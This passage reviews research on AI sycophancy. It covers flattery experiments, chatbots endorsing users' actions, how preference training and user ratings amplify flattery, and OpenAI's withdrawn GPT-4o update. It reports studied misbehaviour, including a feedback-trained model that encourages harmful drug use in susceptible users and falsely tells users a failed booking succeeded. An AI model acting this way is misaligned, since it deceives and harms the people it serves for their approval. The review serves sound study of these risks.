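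A more modest reading is that people had a favourable first impression and then corrected it. The hurried answers support this reading well, but they don't show that the first impression survived the correction, because each person in that comparison answered either quickly or slowly, not both. The evidence that it survived comes mainly from the delayed coupon choice and from the finding that bad news didn't harm the implicit attitudes.

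Even the coupon choice has other possible explanations. People may remember a message for longer than they remember why they distrusted it, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. After three days, participants may have remembered a pleasant leaflet but forgotten their objections to it, so their attitude toward the store recovered. The flattering store may also have been easier to remember. Both explanations require participants to have only one attitude toward the store. The difference between these explanations hardly matters to a company, since it gains the customer under all of them.

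People can also hold mixed opinions consciously. In *When Flattery Backfires*, an online experiment in which 167 people interacted with a brand's AI sales agent, flattering replies made the agent seem both warmer and less authentic, and participants could report both impressions.

Main, Dahl and Darke make nearly the opposite claim to Chan and Sengupta, who hold that the automatic reaction to flattery is favourable and that distrust comes with thought. In their sunglasses study, *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion...* (full title in Insurance Journal, 2007), the researchers examined whether shoppers' distrust is deliberate or automatic. Dahl concluded that shoppers have an "automatic mistrust" of flattery from a salesperson.

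The results may conflict partly because each team measured something different. The sunglasses buyers rated a clerk's trustworthiness, while the students mainly rated a leaflet and a store. A person can like a compliment and distrust whoever gave it. The setting may also matter, because a clerk standing nearby could trigger a habit of suspicion that a leaflet does not. But these differences don't fully explain the conflict, since the hurried students also judged the store more sincere, which is close to trusting it. On the present evidence, it is unsafe to assume that people always react warmly to flattery at first.

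### Small samples and a single leaflet

HKUST and Medical Economics report only one sample size, 55 students, which is small for a study that compares groups. Neither gives group sizes for the coupon experiment. If each group had 30 people, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the 26-point difference would run from about 3 to 49 points. That range includes effects that would be hard to notice in practice as well as effects that would greatly interest any advertiser.

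The participants were also students, and the compliments concerned fashion. Students may care more than older shoppers about looking stylish, and they had nothing at stake in judging an imaginary store. A customer deciding whether to renew a subscription has to consider the price, and after months of use knows much more about the product than someone who has only read a leaflet.

A limited search of PubMed, a database of biomedical research, found no direct replication of the 2010 experiments. PubMed covers few marketing journals, so one may well exist elsewhere. Cavazza and Guidetti's experiments are independent evidence that flattery raises liking, but they used no time limit or delay, and their participants were not especially suspicious, so they don't test whether a favourable reaction survives once people have seen through the praise. The finding is best treated as plausible but unconfirmed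 until another team repeats the coupon experiment with a larger sample.

Chan and Sengupta also write, in *Flattery will get you everything* (2017), that a salesperson's convincing compliments may persuade a customer to return to the store. Subscription businesses need repeat custom, but this claim concerns compliments that customers believe. The coupon experiment tested the effect of a blatant compliment on a single choice and did not measure whether customers returned.

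The leaflet experiments also do not show what happens when the flattery continues. A chatbot can compliment a user many times a day on things the user has written, which should make its praise more believable than a leaflet's. Each new compliment might renew the favourable reaction before it fades, or it might equally remind the user that the chatbot praises everything.

*Sincere praise and flattery* (Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 34 students in Japan repeatedly searched for a letter on a screen while cartoon faces gave feedback. One face's praise depended on how fast the student had been. Another gave the same praise for fast and slow answers, and a third showed only a row of Xs. The students had 90 practice trials to learn which face was which, then did 144 more in a brain scanner. The constant praise pleased them more than the Xs did, but less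 than the praise that depended on their speed. The right nucleus accumbens, a brain area that responds to rewards, was also more active for the praise that depended on speed. If chatbot users react in the same way, constant praise would still please them somewhat after they had learned to expect it, but a company could please them more with praise that its chatbot sometimes withheld.

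## Whether people like flattering machines more and come back to them

The compliments in Chan and Sengupta's leaflet were obviously meant to attract customers to a shop. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) used a laboratory computer, which had nothing to sell, to test whether flattery works when it comes from a machine and people know that it means nothing.

In one experiment, 41 people worked with a computer on a cooperative task. The computer gave one group sincere praise, another flattery, and the rest generic feedback. The flattered participants knew that the compliments were unrelated to their performance. Even so, compared with the generic-feedback group, they felt better, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. Their answers resembled those of the group that received sincere praise.

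Fogg and Nass's experiment had about 14 people per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between flattery and sincere praise. The students in Fujiwara and colleagues' study saw both kinds and preferred praise that depended on their performance. Fogg and Nass gave each participant only one kind, so participants couldn't compare the two. A person who talks to only one chatbot similarly has little basis for comparison.

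Flattery from a machine seems to work even when the machine isn't humanlike. In *The more humanlike, the better?* (2010), participants played a trivia game with a computer that spoke in either a synthetic or a recorded human voice, and the human voice did not make its flattery more effective. These older computers only gave compliments, though, while a chatbot can also take the user's side in an argument.

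### How often chatbots take the user's side

In their *Science* paper *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI systems endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. An AI judge, which the researchers checked against human annotators, classified most of the replies.

| Prompts | Humans who endorsed the action | Average for the 11 models |
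|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had found in the wrong | 0%, because of how the team chose the posts | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | No human comparison | 47% |

The paper's best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The gap in the advice data is much larger. The human endorsement rate there was 39%, so a rate 49% higher would be about 58%. The model rates listed in the preprint, which has the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), average 87%. That is 48 percentage points above the human rate, or more than twice as high.

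The 49% is probably the average of the results for the three sets of prompts, which were 48, 51 and 47. If so, it combines two differences from a human rate with one rate that isn't compared with humans, and the correct unit is percentage points. News reports have repeated the ambiguity. For example, Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives the advice result as "48 percent more than humans".

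The 87% figure covers only replies that explicitly endorsed or explicitly rejected the user's action, because the study's annotators often disagreed about the rest. This excluded between 57% and 86% of each model's replies to the advice questions. GPT-4o endorsed the action 577 times, rejected it 55 times, and did neither clearly in 2,349 replies. It therefore explicitly endorsed the user's action in about 19% of all its replies, compared with 12% for humans. By that measure, all but two of the models, Qwen and Mistral-7B, still endorsed users more than humans did.

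In the team's tests, run between March and August 2025, the models differed widely in how often they endorsed the harmful acts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 endorsed 29% of them and GPT-4o 67%, again counting only explicit replies. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell subscriptions, so a shared commercial motive can't explain a gap that large.

### What users think of a chatbot that tells them they are right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, registering their analysis plans in advance. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from Reddit and read a single reply. In one dilemma, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Half the participants read that they were not in the wrong, and half read that they were.

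In the third experiment, participants described a real conflict from their own lives to one of two versions of GPT-4o, over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat it as the opposite. They instructed both to be polite and empathic.

The table gives the change in average ratings when the AI sided with the user, relative to when it did not.

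| Rating | Imagined dilemma (804 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

The remaining experiment, with 801 people, had similar results. Participants felt 43% more in the right and were 21% less willing to make amends. The experiment also labelled some replies as written by a person and others as written by an AI. The AI label lowered participants' opinion of the reply but did not weaken its influence on them. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person in the dilemma, 75% of those the AI had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50%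 of those it had supported.

The 13% is a rise in an average rating, not in the number of people who would come back. In the first experiment, it amounted to about half a point on a scale from 1 to 7, which is a modest effect, though a single reply produced it.

These experiments lack a neutral chatbot, so participants who preferred the supportive version may have liked the support or just disliked hearing that their conduct was morally unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that people often took neutral replies as tacit approval. They also found that GPT-4o and GPT-5, given the same conversations without special instructions, endorsed users about as often as the supportive version did. The comparison is therefore roughly between an ordinary commercial chatbot and an unusually severe one. It suggests that a company would lose goodwill if its chatbot condemned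 customers, but not that more flattery would gain it any.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found in three political experiments with 3,285 people that participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to interact with them. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), three groups in the first experiment discussed gun control with GPT-4o. It validated the first group's views, questioned the second's, and had no special instructions for the third. A fourth group discussed cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

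The third experiment is the most relevant to profit because it separated the effects of facts from those of validation. Some chatbots presented facts about the topic, and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. If the result holds for subjects other than gun control, a company that wanted only to please its users would not need to mislead them.

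Participants also regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The people described in the last section discounted a leaflet's flattery because they recognised it, but someone who mistakes a chatbot's agreement for fairness has no reason to discount it.

### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot, which the other experiments lacked. Their sycophantic version of GPT-4o affirmed the user's views, while their neutral version gave several perspectives without taking sides. They ran the neutral replies through the model a second time to remove any validating language. The five studies had 3,075 participants in total.

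The first two studies compared what people want from a chatbot with what they get. Participants seeking advice on a personal problem wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI. Yet those who then talked to the sycophantic AI rated it higher on both than others rated the neutral one. Its ratings for practical advice and new perspectives were no higher. This fits Gordon's finding that ingratiation improves liking more than it improves judgements of performance.

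In the third study, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. If this feeling makes users stop typing sooner, it would suit a company that sells subscriptions better than one that sells advertising.

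The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants in three groups had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and a fourth group used no AI. The topics mostly involved doing something of doubtful wisdom, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do some harm. The main differences between the sycophantic and neutral groups were these:

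- People normally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group on a seven-point scale, and by the end its members were nearly as inclined to ask the AI.
- Satisfaction with real-life social interactions was lower in the sycophantic group, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.
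- The sycophantic group felt better understood by the AI from the start, and this feeling also grew faster.

The first two effects are small (Cohen's *d* of about 0.2), meaning the group averages differed by about a fifth of the typical spread between individuals. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a random member of the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random member of the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

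Du and colleagues had warned that prolonged sycophantic praise could make users emotionally dependent and weaken their bonds with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues found a milder effect after three weeks. People felt differently about their social lives but had not withdrawn from them, though three weeks may be too short for dependence to develop.

The leaflet experiments had not settled whether the effect of flattery would wear off with repetition. Over the 12 sessions it did not, at least for affirmation. People's mood after the conversations stayed flat or declined slightly, but it remained better with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one, and people still found the sycophantic AI more helpful. These differences lasted even though the sycophantic AI had no memory of earlier conversations, a feature many commercial products now offer.

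In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often cited its objectivity. Based on these results, a company offering only one chatbot would probably choose the sycophantic style, although 45% of participants preferred one of the others.

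### Do users want more flattery than they already get?

A company that already sells a fairly sycophantic chatbot needs to know whether making it more sycophantic would please users further. Naveed and Fain (2026) tested this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* by comparing versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic with the same model given no such instructions.

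In tests where a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong or alternative answer, the objective version of the AI was still right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one version. In one study, 200 people discussed social media moderation, a four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. In the other, 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones, and got feedback from the AI on their drafts.

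Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly either, so users who got the more sycophantic feedback had no obvious reason to complain based on their results.

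These findings are consistent with the earlier ones if the benefit of sycophancy levels off. Cheng and colleagues compared ordinary levels of endorsement with condemnation, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared affirmation with a chatbot whose validating language they had removed. In both cases, the less sycophantic option was well below the level of a normal product, and people liked it less. Naveed and Fain started from the normal product and detected no benefit from making it more sycophantic. If so, companies' incentive is mainly to keep existing flattery rather than add more.

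The evidence for levelling off is weaker than the evidence that users dislike the objective version. Each study had only about 50 users per version. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, a real effect as small as the ones Ibrahim and colleagues found would be statistically significant only about one time in six. A company with millions of users could detect a gain that Naveed and Fain would probably miss.

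### Praise and agreement have different effects on trust

Most of these studies tested agreement or endorsement, and any praise came along with it. In the pregnancy dilemma, for example, the reply that sided with the user also praised him for being thoughtful. Agreement and praise are hard to separate in practice. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, people rated chatbots built to be high or low in sycophancy. The high-sycophancy chatbots scored higher on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, although the difference in excitement was much smaller.

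In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. The versions differed in whether they adopted the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and in whether their tone was complimentary or neutral. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Adopts the user's opinion | Keeps presenting both sides |
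|---|---|---|
| Complimentary tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The chatbot that complimented users seemed less authentic when it also agreed with them, while the neutral one seemed more authentic when it agreed. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one pleasant signal at face value, but that two together prompt them to use their persuasion knowledge and think about motives. If so, a chatbot would flatter most effectively by shifting toward the user's opinion without giving compliments.

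Compliments also gave the chatbot more social presence, the sense of dealing with someone rather than a program, and greater social presence went with more trust and a stronger intention to keep using it. A company that adds compliments to an agreeable chatbot would therefore gain through social presence and lose through authenticity. The study's results for trust and continued use come from a statistical analysis of these separate routes, and it doesn't clearly establish which effect is larger.

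The test of praise was also rather weak. Participants rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for how complimentary and warm it was, and the supposedly neutral one 4.81. Strong effects from such a small difference in tone would be surprising, and heavy praise could have effects that this experiment could not detect.

Cheng and colleagues found a result consistent with this in their first experiment, which also varied whether the reply sounded like a warm friend or a machine. Siding with the user raised trust in the AI's integrity by about 0.6 points when the reply sounded like a machine, but by almost nothing when it sounded friendly. This interaction was only just statistically significant, so it is supporting evidence at best, but it comes from a different team and task.

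Agreement can also reduce trust when users can notice that it is wrong. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people worked on a task with a language model, which agreed with false beliefs for some of them. These users relied on the model only 58% of the time, and their stated trust in it fell during the task, while the other group's rose. Someone who asks whether they were right to leave a sibling off a party list can't check the answer in the same way. That may be why people respond so much better to agreement in experiments on personal advice and politics than in those on matters of fact.

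### When a sales chatbot pays the compliment

Compliments are tied more directly to revenue when the chatbot is selling something. In *When Flattery Backfires*, a flattering sales agent seemed warmer but less authentic. Warmth should help a sale and doubts about authenticity should hurt it, so this result doesn't show whether compliments increase sales. Sun and Wang's participants had similar doubts about a chatbot that sold nothing, which suggests that the praise itself causes some of the doubt, even without a visible sales motive.

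Games praise players constantly. *The Negative Effects of Praise and Flattery in Games* (2015) argues that players find it hard to tell praise for an accomplishment from praise for nothing, and that praise can make them self-conscious. A shopping assistant that praises every choice could create the same problem, because a customer who hears that three jackets look wonderful learns nothing about which to buy. This is an analogy, though, and testing the effect on purchases would require an experiment in which customers spend their own money.

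### Saying they will return, and returning

People can say they would use a chatbot again without spending the time to return or the money to subscribe. The studies differ in how close they come to measuring whether people do either.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Compared with | Evidence about further use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogg and Nass | Praise | Generic feedback | None |
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsement of actions | Disapproval | Stated likelihood of return |
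| Rathje and colleagues | Agreement and validation | Disagreement | Choice of chatbot during the study |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirmation of views | Neutral and challenging replies | Choice of chatbot; dropout over three weeks |
| Sun and Wang | Praise and agreement, separately | Neutral tone, both sides of the issue | Stated intention to continue |
| Naveed and Fain | Sycophancy in general | The ordinary model and an objective one | Satisfaction only |

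People say they are more willing to return to flattering chatbots, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Cheng and colleagues found it in all three of their experiments, with 2,405 people. The studies by Rathje and by Ibrahim and their colleagues provide somewhat stronger evidence because participants chose between chatbots, but the researchers had designed the options, and nobody had to pay.

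The closest thing to data on actual retention is the dropout rate in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study. About 84% of the people in the AI groups completed all 12 sessions, and the rate did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sycophancy brings people back, because the researchers paid participants and added a $10 bonus for finishing, which gave people a good reason to return to a chatbot they didn't much like. With roughly 350 people in each group, the study could also have missed a difference of about five percentage points, which would matter a great deal to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

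None of these experiments recorded a subscription, a renewal or a purchase. To test whether flattery affects spending, researchers would need to run an A/B test on paying customers over several billing periods. An AI company can do this at any time, but outside researchers would need its cooperation.

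## How users' approval trains a model to flatter

AI companies compare versions of their chatbots on real users and train new versions partly on those users' reactions. Flattery can therefore get into a product during training, which can make the replies people like more common, and again when the company chooses which version to release, if it picks the one people like best.

### From a thumbs-up to a new version

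In its account of the update it withdrew in April 2025, OpenAI explained how it produces a new version of ChatGPT. It starts with a model that can already write text and trains it to imitate good answers by people or existing models, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. After that, the process works like this:

1. The model writes candidate replies to a prompt.
2. Several reward signals score each reply. They reflect whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.
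3. OpenAI adjusts the model so that it produces high-scoring replies more often and low-scoring ones less often.
4. Staff run fixed tests on the new version and spend time talking to it, which they call a "vibe check".
5. A small number of users get the new version in an A/B test. OpenAI compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and how they use the product.
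6. If the results look good, OpenAI launches the version, and its users' ratings can feed into the next round of training.

Training involves far more replies than people could rate, so companies commonly collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict how people would judge other replies. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and some Reddit users blamed it for ChatGPT's flattery. If the raters liked flattery, the reward model will predict that others like it too, even in replies to prompts that no one rated.

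The A/B test is a weak safeguard against this, because it relies on much the same evidence as the training. Users who gave flattering replies a thumbs-up before will probably do so again during the test. Staff who talk to the new version provide a more independent check.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a mediocre business plan, and the company scores each reply from 0 to 1 for quality and for user approval. The weight on approval is *w*:

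total reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

A model might be trained to maximize a weighted sum of a reply's quality and the user's approval. If a user asks about a business plan, a candid reply might explain that the plan has no obvious customers and score 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval. A flattering reply might call the plan brilliant and score 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. With these invented numbers, the flattering reply gets the higher total whenever approval has more weight than quality.

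| Weight on approval (*w*) | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The candid reply's total is 0.8 − 0.2*w* and the flattering reply's is 0.5 + 0.4*w*, so the flattering reply scores higher once the weight *w* passes 0.5. Someone might raise the weight from 0.4 to 0.6, which is enough to change the result, for the sensible reason that users know what they find helpful.

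The threshold also depends on how well the company can measure quality. If the quality graders are slightly swayed by the flattery and give the flattering reply 0.6 instead of 0.5, it wins as soon as *w* passes 0.4. If the user had asked a factual question and the flattering reply was plainly wrong, its quality score might be 0.1, and it would win only if *w* were above 0.7. Approval should therefore distort personal advice, such as whether to leave a partner, more than arithmetic, because graders have no correct answer to check the advice against.

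### Do the people who rate replies prefer agreement?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's ratings in Anthropic's training data favored replies that agreed with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of replies in which crowd workers had marked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and the workers also tended to prefer the more truthful reply.

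They also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2, using 266 common misconceptions. The model rated a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure partly reflects a preference for good writing, because the researchers had selected each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts, while the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the persuasive reply. But on the hardest misconceptions, the model still rated the false reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also preferred the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

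During reinforcement learning with this preference model, Claude 2 became more inclined to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same preference model to pick the best of several replies from an earlier model, some kinds of sycophancy decreased.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) object that agreement is often the right response. They graded replies in three sets of human preference data, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

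| Dataset | Who chose | Gap overall | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers imagining themselves as the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing chatbots | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That is fair for the overall gaps, which are small and often largest where agreement is appropriate. The 2023 study also used the HH-RLHF dataset, and both teams found a modest preference there. But the Chatbot Arena voters were real users judging replies to their own messages, so of the three groups they most resemble people pressing a thumbs-up button. When a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, these voters strongly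 favoured the more agreeable reply.

Companies can also have an AI model grade the replies, but this may not remove the problem. The Meta team asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy. The team didn't mention sycophancy, but the criteria for supportiveness still rewarded replies that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each set of criteria. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 36.9% when they trained it on criteria for the opposite values. The team had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values gave mixed results.

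Sycophancy also appears before any training on ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it at successive stages of training and found that supervised fine-tuning generally caused the largest single increase, especially in validation of the user. There were exceptions, such as SycEval, on which fine-tuned models gave up correct answers less often than the models they came from. The finding shifts some of the blame away from ratings, but perhaps not all of it, because the answers used for fine-tuning can come from existing models, as some of OpenAI's do. If ratings had made those models sycophantic, the next model would learn sycophancy from their answers.

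### How training amplifies a small preference

A modest preference among raters can have a large effect on a chatbot. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens for prompts in which the user holds a false belief. They divided a model's possible replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. A small amount of training makes agreement more common if the reward model scores the agreeing replies higher on average, and less common if it scores the corrections higher.

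In their idealised version of training, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

old probability × e^(*β* × reward)

where *β* measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. The business plan shows what this means in practice. With *w* at 0.6, the flattering reply's reward is 0.74 and the candid reply's is 0.68, a gap of only 0.06. Suppose the model initially flatters 20% of the time. With *β* at 10, training raises this to 31%, and with *β* at 50, to 83%. With *w* at 0.4, the gap has the same size but favours candour, and training with *β* at 10 reduces flattery to 12%.

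Under strong training, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can make agreement more common, even if agreeing replies score lower on average than other replies. A model that never agrees with a false belief won't start, because this kind of training can only multiply a reply's existing probability, which is zero here.

Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward gap back to the raters. The gap depends on how strongly people prefer one reply to another, as well as how often they do. Suppose a model can give ten equally common agreeing replies. Raters choose each of the first nine over the correction 60% of the time, but choose the tenth only 1% of the time. The average of the log-odds is then slightly below zero, so the reward model scores the correction higher than the agreeing replies on average, even though raters prefer nine of the ten to the correction.

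The researchers tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several replies, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

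So on most of these questions, the reward favoured telling the user the truth. But the questions had checkable answers, and the experiment did not cover compliments or personal advice, where the Chatbot Arena data suggest a stronger pull towards agreement.

The theory also suggests a remedy, penalizing replies that agree with a false belief. In the business-plan example with *w* at 0.6, if the flattering reply counts as agreeing with a false belief, a penalty of 0.06 would be just enough to stop training from increasing flattery. Shapira and colleagues proved that a penalty of this kind changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing an increase. But they did not train a model with it, and it requires a reliable way to detect unwarranted agreement. It would also leave the model as sycophantic as it was before this stage of training.

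The researchers expect ratings to be most biased when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because raters who share a user's misconception will prefer replies that agree with it. They have not tested this, but chatbot users who press a thumbs-up button are rating replies to their own prompts.

### Training on users' own ratings

Users' ratings appeal to companies because they are free and plentiful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what might happen if a company relied on such ratings. They repeatedly trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models.

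In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. The model had gone through safety training and almost never encouraged them at first, but it learned to within a few rounds. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, and the model began telling them the booking had succeeded.

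Not everyone rewards such behaviour, so the researchers made most of the therapy users sensible. Even when only 2% approved of harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The profiles of the 2% originally described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed those descriptions.

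A company that checked only average behaviour could easily miss this. The trained models' scores on standard sycophancy tests hardly changed, and didn't change at all when 2% of users were affected. The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. When the researchers used another AI model to remove problematic conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its success but began to talk users out of their trips.

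Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show what such training can produce but not how often it does. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, from Anthropic and elsewhere, studied real users' conversations with Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Where the risk was false beliefs, the most common cause was sycophantic validation.

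Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations the researchers analysed. They then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average interaction.

Approval was also above average when there were signs that a user had actually come to believe something false. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then writing that it "wasn't me". Users can evidently penalise harm they notice, but someone who has been convinced of a conspiracy theory by a chatbot may be grateful to it.

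The comparison doesn't establish that users prefer to be flattered. Only some people rate their conversations, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody saw an alternative reply to compare. Someone who asks for a ready-made message and gets one may be pleased with the help rather than the flattery.

The same study suggests that a company can avoid passing on the full bias in its users' ratings. The researchers took 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and had one of Anthropic's preference models pick the best of up to 32 candidate replies to each. This neither increased nor decreased disempowering replies by much. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which may have offset users' short-term preferences.

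### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update is the best-documented case of the whole loop in a commercial product. The company published its own account, and the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for its investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025; reprinted by Khaleej Times).

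In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalled that the decision was controversial because researchers asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

That month engineers built many versions of an update to GPT-4o, the default model at the time. The update combined several changes, including better memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In the worked example, this corresponds to raising *w*.

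According to *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users evidently liked something other than greater ability, though that could have been clarity or tone as well as flattery.

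The handful of versions with the best scores for intelligence and safety went into an A/B test. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. They gave no figure for the increase. HH differed from the other versions in more than its flattery, so the test can't show how much of the increase flattery caused.

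HH still had to pass a vibe check by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in exaggerated language. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had found the model's behaviour "slightly" off. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

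OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI gave more weight to good test results and satisfied users than to the judgement of a few experts, and completed the launch on Friday, April 25.

Many users immediately complained that ChatGPT was giving them unearned praise. When one asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had overlooked how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

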